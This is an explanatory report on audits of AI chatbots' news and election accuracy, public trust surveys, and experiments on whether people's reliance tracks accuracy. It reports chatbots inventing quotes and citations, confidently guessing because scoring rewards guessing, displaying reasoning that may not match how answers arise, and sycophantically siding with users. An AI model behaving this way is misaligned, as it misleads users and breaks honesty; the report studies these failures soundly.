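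The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC-graded answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31 to 25 percent. This comparison is rough. The second round probably had fewer questions about developing stories, which would make it easier, but it used free versions of the assistants, while the first mostly used paid ones. ChatGPT used GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve. Gemini's rate of significant inaccuracies fell from 46 to 25 percent.

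When it released the larger study, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (*EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, Advanced Television, 2026). Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish research organisation, repeated the study and presented its findings in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes them as similar to those from other countries.

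Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also reported that 90 percent of election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but that figure combines factual errors with judgments about political slant and source quality.

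UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports that Forum AI tested eight chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found a factual error in nearly 40 percent of their election answers. The chatbots made more mistakes about voting procedures than about candidates. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a mail-in ballot in Pennsylvania. The deadline was a week earlier, so a voter who believed the answer could have lost her chance to vote by mail.

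A much older model had a much lower error rate. Heesoo Jang of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and her colleagues examined 107 election answers that GPT-4o mini, then the free version of ChatGPT, gave on 25 October 2024. They found inaccuracies in nearly 10 percent, Jang explains in WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (2026). The two teams used different questions and may have counted errors differently, so the higher rate doesn't mean that chatbots have become less accurate. A chatbot that gives longer answers can also fail more often without being less reliable about each fact. If an answer makes 20 statements, each with an independent 98 percent chance of being true, it has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one false statement.

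Some audits deliberately test chatbots on falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims then spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions, most of which don't contain a recent falsehood. Chatbots seem more likely to repeat newer falsehoods. UA.News reports that in a later NewsGuard test, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI summaries repeated a baseless accusation against a Texas politician soon after it appeared, but cited fact-checkers once they had widely debunked it. The Brennan Center for Justice found that leading chatbots rejected familiar conspiracy theories about vote rigging even when users insisted on them.

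For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right and resisted entrenched misinformation. But when asked for the year England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. A one-day test could therefore have marked the same chatbot right or wrong on that question.

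The 2026 results suggest that newer chatbots are fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods but still make mistakes about dates, rules and recent figures. These results can't show how much chatbots have improved since 2025, because the auditors didn't ask the newer models the EBU and BBC's questions. The Polish replication comes closest to a direct comparison, and it suggests little change.

Researchers need to test the AI summaries at the top of search results separately from chatbots, even when the same company makes both. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that Google's summaries did better than its chatbot, Gemini, on legal and health questions but worse on money and consumer rights. In its test of money questions, Which? gave chatbots accuracy scores from 58 percent (ChatGPT and Perplexity) to 67 percent (Gemini). Copilot and Google's summaries both quoted capital gains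 tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

Reporters Without Borders found chatbots citing content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The harm from such a citation depends on the rest of the answer, since a chatbot may cite a state outlet in order to rebut it.

### Which errors a user could notice

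Readers can easily see when a source is missing, as in the 42 percent of Gemini's answers in the EBU and BBC study that had no link to any specific page. They can also expose an invented link with a single click. It takes longer to discover that a real page doesn't contain the claim attached to it, a practice the Finnish broadcaster Yle called "ceremonial citations". Few people would find out, because few check the sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in a survey covering 27 markets, only 4 percent said they always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19 percent for search engines.

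False statements usually look like true ones. For example, Perplexity answered that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law doesn't regulate it. Occasionally an answer contradicts itself, as when Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. Invented quotes are harder to spot because quotation marks make a claim look as though somebody has checked it. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity produced two quotes that the graders could not find anywhere and altered a third. A user could have caught all three by searching for the exact words.

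People who don't follow a subject have the most need to ask about it, but they are less likely to notice when an answer is out of date. Most people in Britain would have noticed the error when DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September 2026, since Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Far fewer know the weekly allowance for asylum seekers. In TRT Haber's account of the Full Fact audit, Gemini and Claude sometimes gave it as £8.86, although it had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. The date on a linked page can help readers spot outdated information. For example, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006.

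Gemini made a subtler mistake with dates when asked how many migrants reached Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526, but that total went up to the end of 1 August. Its answer of 12,210 therefore wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August, and a user who checked only the subtraction would not have found the error.

Readers can sometimes tell from the wording that a claim is an opinion. Copilot stated as a fact that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". A careful reader might recognise this as a judgment, but she would have to check the source to learn that it came from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra.

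Omissions are the hardest to notice, because every sentence in the answer may be true. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini drew on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. Its answer left out the two constitutional changes that made his long rule possible, which a reader would notice only if they already knew about them. Jang argues that auditors should therefore also ask whether a factually correct answer leaves people confused because it lacks context.

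A confident tone is weak evidence that an answer is correct. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that they had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

### Why models guess

Chatbots in the EBU and BBC study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Kalai and co-authors, argues that models guess because training and testing "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Many facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. A model that lacks such a fact can answer that it doesn't know or produce a plausible guess, and the usual way of scoring tests favours the guess.

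Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average if it answers and none if it doesn't. Guessing therefore raises its average score even when *p* is one in a hundred. Developers who choose between models by their scores on such tests will tend to choose the ones that guess.

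Kalai and co-authors propose telling the model that it should answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 90 percent sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer. One that is 60 percent sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should say that it doesn't know. At exactly 75 percent the model expects nothing either way.

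The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both answer the same 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 10 right. Under ordinary scoring, the model that guesses gets 80 points and the other gets 70. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the model that guesses loses 60 points for its 20 wrong answers and ends with 20, while the other still has 70.

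The remedy works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95 percent sure that Francis is still pope will answer under either rule. The best threshold depends on what the answer is for. A tenant who wants to know how long she has to contest an eviction might prefer a threshold of 0.95, which makes the penalty 19 points, while someone settling a bet could accept a much lower one.

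The history of chatbots fits this account. According to NewsGuard figures cited by the EBU and BBC, chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, while the rate at which they gave false information nearly doubled. Another explanation for the increase is that chatbots started searching the web in that period, which exposed them to more false pages. Audits can also make chatbots look more accurate when they refuse to answer. The EBU and BBC excluded refusals before calculating error rates, so a chatbot that refused every hard question would have had a lower error rate, but there were so few refusals that this hardly affected their results.

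### Chatbots against the alternatives

In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines, using 30 questions they wrote based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

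NPR counted how often each tool failed to challenge a false narrative at all. Chatbots did better than traditional search results and AI summaries did worse, although the summaries still challenged the narrative in most cases. The test favours chatbots in one respect, because a list of links isn't meant to rebut anything and a reader can choose the most reliable page from it. It is still a useful corrective to audits that report only chatbots' failures. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that all news organisations occasionally make the kinds of errors they found, but they didn't measure how often.

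On the social network X, people can ask Grok, the site's own chatbot, whether a post is true. They can also wait for a Community Note, a short correction that volunteers write and X displays if it scores well enough. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Volunteers wrote no note at all for 84.4 percent of these posts, and only 968 had a displayed note when the researchers collected the data. Grok answered 30,390 queries about the same posts, with a median delay of 59 seconds. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first query to Grok.

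Community Notes also does not help someone who wants to confirm that a post is accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes verifying posts in the sample, but X's scoring code excludes such notes from display. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found that the two systems overlapped on only 7,745 of the 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about.

These figures measure speed and coverage, so they don't show that Grok is as accurate as the volunteers. A wrong answer within a minute could do more harm than no note at all. Full Fact (2026) reports that several chatbots gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, in some cases after Full Fact had published articles on them. Comparing Grok with human fact-checkers is also becoming harder, because AI now writes some of the notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), which evaluates notes written by language models, cites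 a report that eight AI bots write half of all Community Notes.

### What audits miss

An AI system's measured error rate depends on which questions it is asked. The EBU and BBC chose questions on which most of the broadcasters had published articles, so the chatbots had material to find. They may find none when a tenant asks about her city's ordinance. Auditors can test more questions by generating them automatically. The Open Data Institute did this with more than 22,000 queries about British public services and checked the answers against the government's website. Generated questions may still differ from what people type, particularly when a user has misunderstood her situation and repeats the mistake in her question.

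Results also go out of date quickly. By the time the EBU and BBC published their study in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. A daily audit like Full Fact's is better suited to catching such changes, but its 22 questions cover very few subjects.

Audits measure whether an AI system's answers are accurate, but not what people believe after reading them. A user may ignore a false answer or draw a false conclusion from a true one. Measuring the effect on beliefs requires testing users. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, did this by measuring how using AI for political information affected people's knowledge.

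## Who trusts AI answers and who relies on them

*Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) presents an online survey that the polling company YouGov ran for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. YouGov questioned 18,921 people in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, Britain and the United States between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). The samples match each country's population on age, gender, region, education and political leaning, but they exclude people who are not online, so they probably overstate AI use slightly.

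In the six countries that also took part in earlier years, 38 percent of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 percent in 2025 and 11 percent in 2024. According to Felix Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), 24 percent had used it that week to research a topic, 20 percent to ask for advice and 18 percent to ask factual questions. Only 9 percent had used it for news, though that was three times the share in 2024.

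The Reuters Institute questioned nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets in January and February for its other, much broader survey, the *Digital News Report 2026* (Tobitt, *Publishing trends for 2026*, 2026). Ten percent used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent called AI their main source of news, according to the report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026).

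Other surveys have found much higher figures because their questions were different. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked 5,397 adults whether they had used AI to access news in the past month, and 21 percent said yes, according to Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*. People are more likely to have done this at least once in the past month than in the past week.

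Estimates of how many Americans get political information from chatbots can vary widely with what counts as use. In *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, Shin (2026), of Washington University in St. Louis, reports that about two in ten of the 2,954 Americans surveyed in October 2025 had got political information from a chatbot in the past week. When Shin asked those 682 people what they had used chatbots for, only a third chose "finding information about politics", or about 8 percent of the whole sample. Some of the others may have come across politics while asking about something else, and 44 percent of the 682 had checked current events, which many people would call politics. Both the two in ten and the 8 percent are far below the 57 percent of Americans who regularly interacted with AI for any purpose, according to an April 2025 Pew Research Center report that Shin cites.

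### Why the trust figures range from 12 to 76 percent

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin | US adults | Chatbots as a source of political information | 12% |
| Reuters Institute | People who don't use chatbots | News from chatbots | 17% |
| Reuters Institute | Everyone | News from chatbots | 20% |
| Reuters Institute | Chatbot users | News from chatbots | 44% |
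| Simon | People who used AI for news | The answers | 72% |
| Simon | People who used AI for factual questions | The answers | 75% |
| Simon | People who used AI for advice | The answers | 76% |

Shin's figure is lowest partly because it counts only people who trust chatbots on politics "most of the time" or "just about always". More than half of the respondents said they almost never trust them on politics.

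The 44 and 72 percent figures are harder to reconcile, since both describe people who use AI. The surveys covered different countries, and one was about news from chatbots in general, while the other was about answers people had got themselves. Someone may well think that chatbots get the news wrong for other people but answer her own questions well.

The high figures among users are weak evidence that the answers deserve trust. People who stop using a chatbot after catching a mistake are no longer users, so their distrust isn't counted in the 72 percent. Using a chatbot may also make people trust it more. The American Press Institute found a similar gap for other sources when it surveyed Americans aged 13 and over. Chatbots came last in public confidence, behind local news, national news and influencers, but all four received similar ratings from the people who use them.

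The people who trust chatbot news and the people who use it also overlap less than one would expect from the averages. Of 100 typical respondents to the *Digital News Report*, about 10 use chatbots for news, and about 4 of those 10 (44 percent) trust chatbot news. About 15 of the 90 non-users (17 percent) trust it too. Most people who trust chatbot news therefore don't get any news that way, and more than half of the users don't say they trust it.

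"Trust in AI" can also refer to trust in other people's use of AI. ECO reports that only 12 percent of the public felt comfortable with news made entirely by AI, in the same survey in which 72 percent of AI news users trusted the answers. The share was 19 percent with some human oversight, 45 percent when a journalist did most of the work with some AI help, and 67 percent when a journalist did it all. Santamato reports in *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* that the share of people who expect AI to make news less trustworthy was 17 percentage points higher than the share who expect it to make news more trustworthy.

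Respondents were optimistic about how scientists, health professionals and AI companies use AI, and pessimistic about its use by governments, politicians, social media companies and the news media. The pessimism was mainly associated with a belief that these groups use AI dishonestly. A person could therefore trust ChatGPT's summary of a budget but distrust the same summary on a minister's website, even if the same model wrote both.

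### Differences by age, country and party

Young people are the most likely to get news from chatbots. In the *Digital News Report*, 17 percent of the youngest group did so each week, compared with 5 percent of the oldest. The pattern was the same for political information in Shin's survey, where 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 had got some from a chatbot in the past week, compared with 11 percent of those 65 and older. Trust was lower than use in both groups, at 17 and 6 percent. At least one in ten young adults had therefore got political information from a source they don't trust most of the time.

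Chatbots have so far mostly reached people who already follow the news. The Reuters Institute found that 18 percent of the heaviest news consumers use them for news, compared with 7 percent of those who get news once a day. Use was also above average among people on the far left (16 percent) and the far right (15 percent), who tend to be more interested in news. These users have other sources to check a chatbot's answer against, so they are less likely to depend on it.

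Use of AI for news has grown mainly in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and in southern and eastern Europe. In the *Digital News Report*, it did not change in Britain or the United States over the year. The later YouGov survey puts the American figure at 12 percent. According to ECO, that rivals the online reach of CNN and the *New York Times*, and among the brands in the *Digital News Report* only Yahoo and Fox News reach more Americans online. The comparison somewhat favors AI because it sets a whole category of products against single outlets. Reach also counts a person who asks one question the same as a person who asks many.

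Americans' use of chatbots for political information hardly differs by party. Shin found that 22 percent of Republicans, 20 percent of independents and 19 percent of Democrats had got political information from chatbots, and only about one in ten in each group trusted them. By contrast, more than half of Democrats trust traditional media, but only about a quarter of Republicans do. The American Press Institute also found no significant party gap in confidence in chatbots. If a chatbot's owner slanted its answers, they would reach supporters of both parties, as few American news outlets do. But the audience would be small and, based on present figures, probably wouldn't trust the answers.

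People who know more about AI seem slightly warier of it. Simon and colleagues gave respondents true-or-false questions about the technology. Among people equally aware of AI products, those who scored higher used and trusted AI a little less, mainly because they knew more about its limitations. The survey doesn't show whether their trust is better calibrated or they are just more cautious in general.

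### People use AI mainly because it is convenient

When asked to choose one or more reasons for using AI, 64 percent of users said that it gets them answers faster or more easily, and 56 percent said that they liked being able to ask in ordinary language and follow up. Only 21 percent said that AI gives them more reliable information than other sources do. Simon concludes that trust does not seem central to why people rely on these systems.

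This is consistent with the finding that about three-quarters of users trust the answers. A person can think an AI answer is good enough without thinking it is better than a newspaper's or a doctor's, and may settle for it if consulting the better source would take an hour.

The *Digital News Report* gives trust a larger role. In markets where more people trust chatbots for news, people also use them more, and the relationship is considerably stronger than for social media. Individuals who trust chatbots are several times more likely to use them for news. The Reuters Institute suggests that trust helps people decide whether to use a chatbot at all, since getting news from one is still a deliberate choice, whereas people on social media often come across news by accident. Its respondents also gave different reasons for using chatbots for news: 42 percent wanted more depth or explanation, and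 39 percent said AI was faster.

The two findings are consistent if people need some minimum of trust before they use a chatbot and, above that minimum, choose it for convenience. But surveys taken at one moment can't establish this, because the same correlation would appear if people started using chatbots for convenience and came to trust them through use.

A source can become widely used without much trust, as social media has. Tobitt reports that 54 percent of people across the 48 markets get news from social and video platforms, slightly more than from television (52 percent) or from news sites and apps (51 percent). In Shin's survey, 89 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 had got political information from social media in the past week and 62 percent from traditional media, although more of them trusted traditional media (roughly 40 percent against 34).

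Britain has a similar split. Ofcom found that users of broadcast, print and radio news rate it as far more accurate and trustworthy than users of newer digital platforms, including AI, rate theirs. Yet search engines, news aggregators, AI, social media and video platforms together take up 26 of the 72 minutes that British adults spend on news each day, more than any other kind of source. AI accounts for only part of that time. If its share grows as social media's did, AI could become a main source for many people who would still trust a newspaper or broadcaster most.

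Usage figures also overstate reliance, because they include people who ask a question and dismiss the reply. People who rely on ChatGPT to save time are not dependent on it, since they could presumably have found the answer elsewhere.

### AI answers that people didn't ask for

Many people now read AI answers without opening a chatbot. In the nine-country survey, 57 percent had seen or used an AI answer or summary in a search engine in the past week, compared with 38 percent who had gone to an AI system for information. A quarter had come across AI on their phones, tablets or computers, and 21 percent on social media and messaging apps. In total, seven in ten had encountered AI in a service they were using for another purpose.

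Distrust protects people less from AI search summaries than from chatbots. Somebody who thinks chatbots make things up can avoid ChatGPT, but if she searches for her city's eviction rules, an AI summary may be the first thing on the page. She can scroll past it, and the 57 percent includes people who did. The figure probably leaves out people who read a summary without realising AI had written it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025) called public trust in such answers "moderate and conditional".

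Search companies decide which questions get an AI summary. As of March 2026, Google had introduced its summaries in every market covered by the *Digital News Report* except France. It withheld them for certain news searches, particularly about breaking stories, and showed links to original reporting instead. A search for the background to one of those stories could still return a summary.

Among people who use generative AI, those who said they now use search engines less outnumbered those who said they use them more by 13 percentage points. The gap for news sites was 3 points. These figures count people rather than searches, so they don't show how much searching fell. In Britain, far more people still use search engines than AI assistants. Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines* reports a YouGov study which found that 85 percent of people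 who search online had used a search engine in the previous 30 days and almost a third had used an AI assistant.

### How often people say they check the source

Across 27 markets, 4 percent of everyone surveyed say they always or often click from chatbots to news sources. Only 9 percent use chatbots for news, which suggests that about 44 percent of those users click through always or often (between 37 and 53 percent, allowing for rounding). The figure for search engines is 19 percent of everyone surveyed, and the gap mostly reflects the much smaller number of people who use chatbots for news. National figures also include people who don't use chatbots for news, so they depend partly on how many people do. The share was 1 percent in Britain, 3 percent in Spain, 4 percent in Argentina and 8 percent in South Korea, where chatbot use is above average.

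At least some people who get news from chatbots check the answers. People who click through from a chatbot are more likely than those who click through from search or social media to want to verify the news or learn more about the source. They are less likely to want more detail, which 51 percent give as a reason, compared with 59 percent for search and 60 percent for social media.

But these are people's own accounts of what they do, and the Reuters Institute warns that respondents may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible. Press Gazette writes that AI answers send very few readers to the original articles. This and the self-reports could both be true, because people may feel that they check often even if they open a link for only a few of the many answers they read.

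## Whether people's trust follows accuracy

Surveys measure how many people trust chatbots, but not whether people trust them when they are right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions about housing and gets 80 right. Two tenants each accept 80 of the answers. One chooses them at random, while the other can partly tell right answers from wrong ones.

| | Chooses at random | Partly tells them apart |
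|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 12 |

A person over-relies on a source when she accepts a wrong answer and under-relies on it when she rejects a right one. Both tenants accept 80 answers from a source that is right 80 percent of the time, so their average level of trust matches its accuracy. But the tenant who chooses at random accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers as well as 80 percent of the right ones, so her trust doesn't follow accuracy at all. If she believes the opposite of every answer she rejects, she gets 68 questions right, fewer than the 80 she would get right by accepting everything. The other tenant, doing the same, gets 84 right. Rejecting answers helps on yes-or-no questions only if more than half of the rejected answers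 are wrong.

People can do better than chance by learning which chatbots are reliable, or by noticing when the one they use is wrong. Experiments have tested both abilities.

### Learning which source is reliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people adjust their trust to an assistant's record of accuracy. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One question asked whether a billiard ball or an exact scale model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

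In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows the share who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, grouped by the adviser's record in the first four.

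| Experiment | People | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The experiments differ in how hard it was to change people's minds. In the first two, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one she had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

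With feedback, people clearly learned from the assistant's record. Without it, they followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38 and 48 percent in the third experiment could be chance, so it doesn't mean that people preferred the bad assistant. The first two experiments used different students at different times, which could have affected the comparison between them. The third avoided this problem by assigning feedback at random.

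People who learn to trust an assistant from its good record can also come to rely on it too much. The 67 percent of participants who gave up a right answer had good reason to trust the assistant, because it had always been reliable, but that trust led them to accept its argument for a wrong answer.

Most participants followed the AI's advice before they had seen any record of its accuracy. In the fourth experiment, 83 percent of those who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50 percent of those who disagreed with a human adviser. Across all conversations, including those where the adviser supported the participant's original answer, participants' final answers matched the AI's 83 percent of the time and the human's 65 percent. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls only when people see evidence of mistakes.

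However, the human advisers were weak competition. They were other participants recruited online who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. Some of the preference for the AI may therefore have been justified, and the result doesn't mean that people would trust a chatbot over their doctor or a well-informed friend.

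People's stated trust matched the assistants' accuracy somewhat better than their behaviour did. In the first experiment, students who had talked to the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 percent of them had just followed its advice. In the second, students who never saw the correct answers still noticed that the always-right assistant made fewer mistakes, but they followed it no more often than the others. A survey alone would have made the students' reliance look more careful than it was.

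Students also could not tell why an assistant was wrong. Those who received feedback thought the always-wrong assistant was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead them. The researchers had actually told it to argue for the wrong answers. Someone who discovers that a chatbot is often wrong about a subject still may not suspect it is a captured source.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

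People who know nothing about a source's record may still recognise some of its false answers. When Jones and colleagues combined suitable conversations from all four experiments, they found that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81 percent of the time when it was right and 71 percent when it was wrong. If people responded to the housing chatbot the same way, they would accept about 65 of its 80 right answers and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. That is hardly better than the tenant who chooses at random, who accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

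People were better at telling correct AI answers from wrong ones when they already felt confident about the question. Among those who were 50 percent sure of their own answer, the AI was only about one percentage point more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. Among those who were 90 percent sure, the difference was about 17 points. This is limited reassurance, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge in these experiments. Participants were wrong on 45 percent of the questions they answered with at least 90 percent confidence, though the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that many people get wrong. Students who claimed more expertise in physics or logic were no harder to mislead, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

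Hearing the assistant's reasons made people more willing to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. In the third experiment, some students saw only the assistant's answer, while others could discuss the question with it. In the first four rounds, without feedback, students who had disagreed with the assistant switched to 25 percent of its right answers and 32 percent of its wrong ones if they saw only the answer, compared with 81 and 48 percent if they could discuss it. Conversation therefore reduced under-reliance by 56 percentage points and increased over-reliance by 16. At these rates, conversation leads to more correct answers than the bare message if the assistant is right in more than about 22 percent of disagreements.

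But students who saw through a false argument didn't become less likely to follow the assistant. They rejected about half of its false answers in the early rounds and followed it just as often in the last one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

Users could avoid some mistakes if they knew how uncertain each answer was. Researchers can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and co-authors asked people to read models' explanations and estimate how likely the answers were to be right, then compared these estimates with the models' confidence.

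They measured both with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers calculate it by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. Suppose people are 90 percent sure of 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60 percent sure of another 50, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 10 points.

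The error was much lower for the models than for the people who read their explanations, on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. The models' probabilities therefore helped indicate which answers were doubtful, but readers couldn't tell which ones from the wording. The study doesn't measure this gap for newer models, which may word their answers differently.

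Many newer chatbots also display reasoning before they answer. The model generates this text and then uses it as input for the final answer, which can make the answer more accurate. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that the displayed reasoning can mislead users about where the answer came from. A phrase about reconsidering the evidence sounds like a person thinking, but the displayed steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "evaluating".

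Lack and colleagues argue that visible reasoning makes a chatbot look like something that can think, and that people then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but they cite research in which an explanation raised trust in an AI even when the explanation's content was random.

The students who discussed questions with an assistant separated true from false better than those who saw only an answer, which gives some reason to be less pessimistic. But they could ask questions and object, which a reader of displayed reasoning may not bother to do. Checking the steps also doesn't always help. When Gemini gave the wrong number of small-boat arrivals for the first half of 2026, it subtracted correctly but started from the wrong total.

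### How sycophancy breaks the link between trust and accuracy

People who can't find out whether a source is right may judge it by whether it agrees with them. According to earlier research that Jones and colleagues discuss, people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, partly because they trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them. Jones and colleagues made this method useless in their experiments by choosing questions so that half of each participant's answers were wrong and the assistant disagreed with half of them. This may be one reason their participants learned so little without feedback.

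Agreement with a person is useful evidence of a source's accuracy when the person is usually right and the source reaches its answers independently. Suppose a tenant is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If her errors and the source's are independent, she will agree with a source of 60 percent accuracy on 54 questions and with a source of 90 percent accuracy on 66. She would agree with a perfect source on 70. A sycophantic chatbot that repeats her own view agrees with her on all 100 but is right on only 70, so if she trusts whichever source agrees with her most, she will choose the chatbot over a perfect source.

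*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States on how people respond to AI that agrees with them. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where users of a Reddit forum had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either defended or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had told to either defend or criticise their actions.

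Participants trusted the agreeable AI more. They rated its competence and integrity 6 to 9 percent higher in the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages, and they rated themselves 13 percent more likely to return to it with similar questions. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot also considered themselves 25 percent more in the right about the conflict and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends.

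If the Reddit users judged the imagined disputes correctly, participants trusted the less accurate reply more. The live conversations show only that agreement raises trust, because nobody independently established who was in the right. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the difference in trust may therefore reflect dislike of a harsh chatbot rather than attraction to an agreeable one.

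Even so, participants didn't seem to notice that the agreeable chatbot was one-sided. They described it as objective or fair about as often as participants described the critical one that way. Existing models often behave this way too. When the researchers gave 11 commercial and open models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases on average. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

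Flattery may also help a chatbot win arguments about facts. In the physics and logic conversations, the odds that participants switched sides were about two and a half times as high when the assistant's first message flattered them. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the difference.

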